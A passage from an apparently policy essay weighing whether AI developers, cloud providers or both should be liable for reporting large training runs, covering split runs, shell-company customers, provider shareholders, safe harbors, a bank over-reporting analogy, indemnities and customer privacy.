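If only providers are liable, nobody has broken the law. If liability is joint, the three providers could be fined over a total that only the developer knew. They could ask the developer to declare its other usage, but they could not check the answer, because rival providers keep their billing records private. If only the developer is liable, the duty falls on the party that knows the total, but officials gain no new way to discover the run.

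Separate liability works better if the reporting threshold is lower for providers than for developers. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If each provider had to report usage above 10^25 operations, or about 6.9 million chip-hours, officials could add up the three reports. The developer would need at least 13 providers to stay below that level at each one.

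The total would not prove that a reportable run took place, but officials could then ask the developer about the usage, and the developer would have to explain it or lie.

The November rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. So an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one customer's chips among its own linked sites. The definition is less likely to cover three unrelated clouds that a customer uses one after another.

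### A customer behind a shell company

Suppose a developer sets up a shell company with no staff or assets to rent $139 million of chip time, enough for about 10^26 operations. If only the developer is liable and officials can't prove who controls the shell, they may win a $300 million judgment that the shell can't pay. The provider can ask who owns the customer, trace the payment and refuse the job. It can also afford a fine, so the case for provider liability is strongest here.

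The law has to specify how far the provider must look into who owns and controls a customer. The 2024 proposal covered individuals who owned at least 25% of a customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. Five people with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to work out who had substantial control. The proposal also did not require providers to verify American customers without foreign owners, so an American developer could have used an American shell company.

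Under the November rule, a Chinese company can't avoid the license requirement by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the requirement depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. That test works for corporate groups, but it would fail if a developer rented through a shell company that a friend owned personally. A reporting law should therefore also require providers to ask who is paying and whom the customer is training the model for.

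### Developers with their own data centers or a provider as shareholder

If only cloud providers were liable, training runs in a developer's own data center would go unreported, because no provider is involved. Making the building's owner liable would not help much, because a landlord may see little more than the electricity bill. The 2024 proposal gives an example in which one company trains a model on machines in another company's building, and the company doing the training has to report. Officials would need inspections to check a developer that owns both the building and the machines.

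A provider may also own part of its customer. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Suppose a provider owns 25% of a developer that would gain $400 million by hiding a training run. The provider's share of the gain would be $100 million, so with a 20% chance of a sanction, its own fine would have to exceed $500 million to outweigh that share.

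Joint liability is easier to justify in this case because the provider shares the profit and, as a major shareholder, can demand answers. The 2024 proposal covered a similar arrangement. A provider that invested in a foreign company partly by giving it computing credits would have had to report if it had reason to believe the company would use them to train a covered model.

| Rule | Split run | Shell company | Developer's own data center | Provider owns part of the developer |
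|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Right party, but hard to detect | Fine may be impossible to collect | Works if officials can inspect | Provider has little reason to speak up |
| Provider alone | Nobody is liable | Provider has good reason to check | Nobody is liable | Provider may profit from silence |
| Separate liability | Officials can add up the reports | Works if the provider must identify owners | Only the developer reports | Both may prefer silence |
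| Joint liability | Providers pay for what they can't see | Provider can pay if the shell can't | Same as developer alone | Provider has a stronger reason to ask |

### Who can prevent the breach most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The developer fits that description for an honest miscount, because it has the training logs and knows which jobs belong to which model. When a customer uses a shell company to evade reporting, the provider can usually prevent the violation at the lowest cost.

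The principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the breach at the lowest cost gives no clear answer when a training run is split across providers. The developer could prevent the breach by filing a form, but a developer that splits a run to hide it doesn't want to. To detect the split, each provider would have to investigate its rivals' business. The government may be able to add up the usage at the lowest cost, but it can't fine itself for failing to do so.

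The costs are also uncertain. In its 2024 proposal, the department estimated that a provider would spend between about $4,000 and $11,000 a year processing reports on AI training and reports from foreign resellers. But its estimate for the whole rule ranged from about $270,000 to $172 million a year, partly because it didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837.

### How much a provider should have to know

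Belfield suggests that sanctions on developers and data centers should depend on their culpability. Strict liability instead penalizes a provider for a missing report even if it could not have known that one was due. That is reasonable for a report on the provider's own chip-hours, which it can count, but not for one on a customer's total across several clouds, which the provider could not find out however careful it was.

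A law could instead punish only providers that "knew or had reason to know" of the run. The 2024 proposal defined knowledge to include awareness that a run was highly probable, which officials could infer from a provider's "willful avoidance of facts". A provider therefore could not protect itself by refusing to look, but it might not know how much suspicion counts as knowledge. In the earlier example of software that flags training runs, only 95 of 590 flagged jobs, or 16%, were training runs. A flag alone would not show a high probability, but a flag on a job for a month-old company that pays from a stranger's account might.

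The standard can also imply a duty to question customers. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a provider could in some cases be liable for aiding and abetting a customer's export violation. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers in those cases to ask whether the customer intended to export the finished model. BIS has since rescinded most of that rule.

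A safe harbor gives providers more certainty by protecting those that complete a set list of checks. The 2024 proposal would have let Commerce exempt providers from the identity checks, but not from reporting AI training, if they had good programs for deterring abuse. A January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip exports to China makes licenses conditional on "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access.

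Vague terms defeat the purpose of a safe harbor. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told "bona fide operators" of data centers that they could keep using certain chips for now if they otherwise followed export rules. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance does not define "bona fide operators."

For training runs, the list could require a provider to identify the owners and payer behind any customer that uses more than 6.9 million chip-hours a year, treat accounts under common control as one customer, and file a usage report. A provider that did this would not be liable for its customer's missing report unless it actually knew about the run. But a dishonest customer can also read the list and arrange its ownership to pass the provider's checks.

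### Over-reporting by banks

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, generally those of $5,000 or more. They can face heavy penalties for missing one but normally none for reporting too many, and federal law protects them from customers' lawsuits over the reports. Banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023.

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. At the median bank, about 4% of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. That figure probably understates how many reports were useful, because the group favors lighter rules and investigators may use a report without contacting the bank. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a model of "crying wolf" that excessive fines can make banks file so many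 reports that the important cases become harder to find.

A cloud provider would face the same incentive to over-report. Suppose a report costs it $5,000, while failing to report a reportable run carries a 20% chance of a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $20 million, so the provider should report any job with more than a 1 in 4,000 chance of being reportable. If it knew that about five of its 2,000 large jobs were reportable but not which ones, it would report all 2,000, and officials would receive about 400 reports for each one they needed.

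A numerical trigger avoids most of this, because the provider counts chip-hours instead of judging whether a customer is suspicious. At $2 an hour, 6.9 million chip-hours cost about $14 million, and few customers spend that much. Providers could still report specific warning signs, such as a false name.

### Contracts that shift the fine

WilmerHale's *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026) advises that data-center contracts should account for regulatory as well as operational risks. A provider facing fines for its customers' runs would probably demand an indemnity, a promise that the customer will repay any fine. If the customer is the hypothetical developer, which can easily repay $300 million, the provider loses most of its reason to check the customer's runs. That matters little if officials can fine the developer directly, but it removes the second check that provider liability was meant to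 add.

An indemnity from a shell company is worthless, so the provider would still have reason to investigate or demand a large deposit. The law could ban indemnities for fines that a provider incurs by knowingly staying silent. It should also override confidentiality clauses, because a large developer could otherwise make its provider promise not to disclose the developer's usage.

### Privacy and competing providers

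Usage reports need not include a customer's data, code or model. In response to an earlier request for comments, several companies and groups cited European and Californian privacy law, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the information it wanted was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. A constitutional objection would probably fail too. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment privacy interest in their banks' records of their accounts. A 2018 decision on phone-location records narrowed that rule, but a company's chip-hours reveal far less than a person's movements.

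Customers have more reason to worry about commercial secrets, because their cloud provider may also be a competitor. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic and competes with it through its Gemini models. Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign customer in a similar position would have had to tell its provider when a run would start and end, how many operations it would use and how it protected the weights. A competing provider could use that information to time its own release.

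Separate liability reduces this problem because the provider can report the chip-hours it already sees, while the customer sends the rest directly to the government. Strict or joint liability makes it worse because the provider would have a legitimate reason to demand its rival's plans and to suspend a job if the answers seemed incomplete. A 30-day suspension could cost the hypothetical developer about $400 million in delayed sales. The law should let a provider file its report and keep the job running, and leave any decision to stop it to officials or a court.
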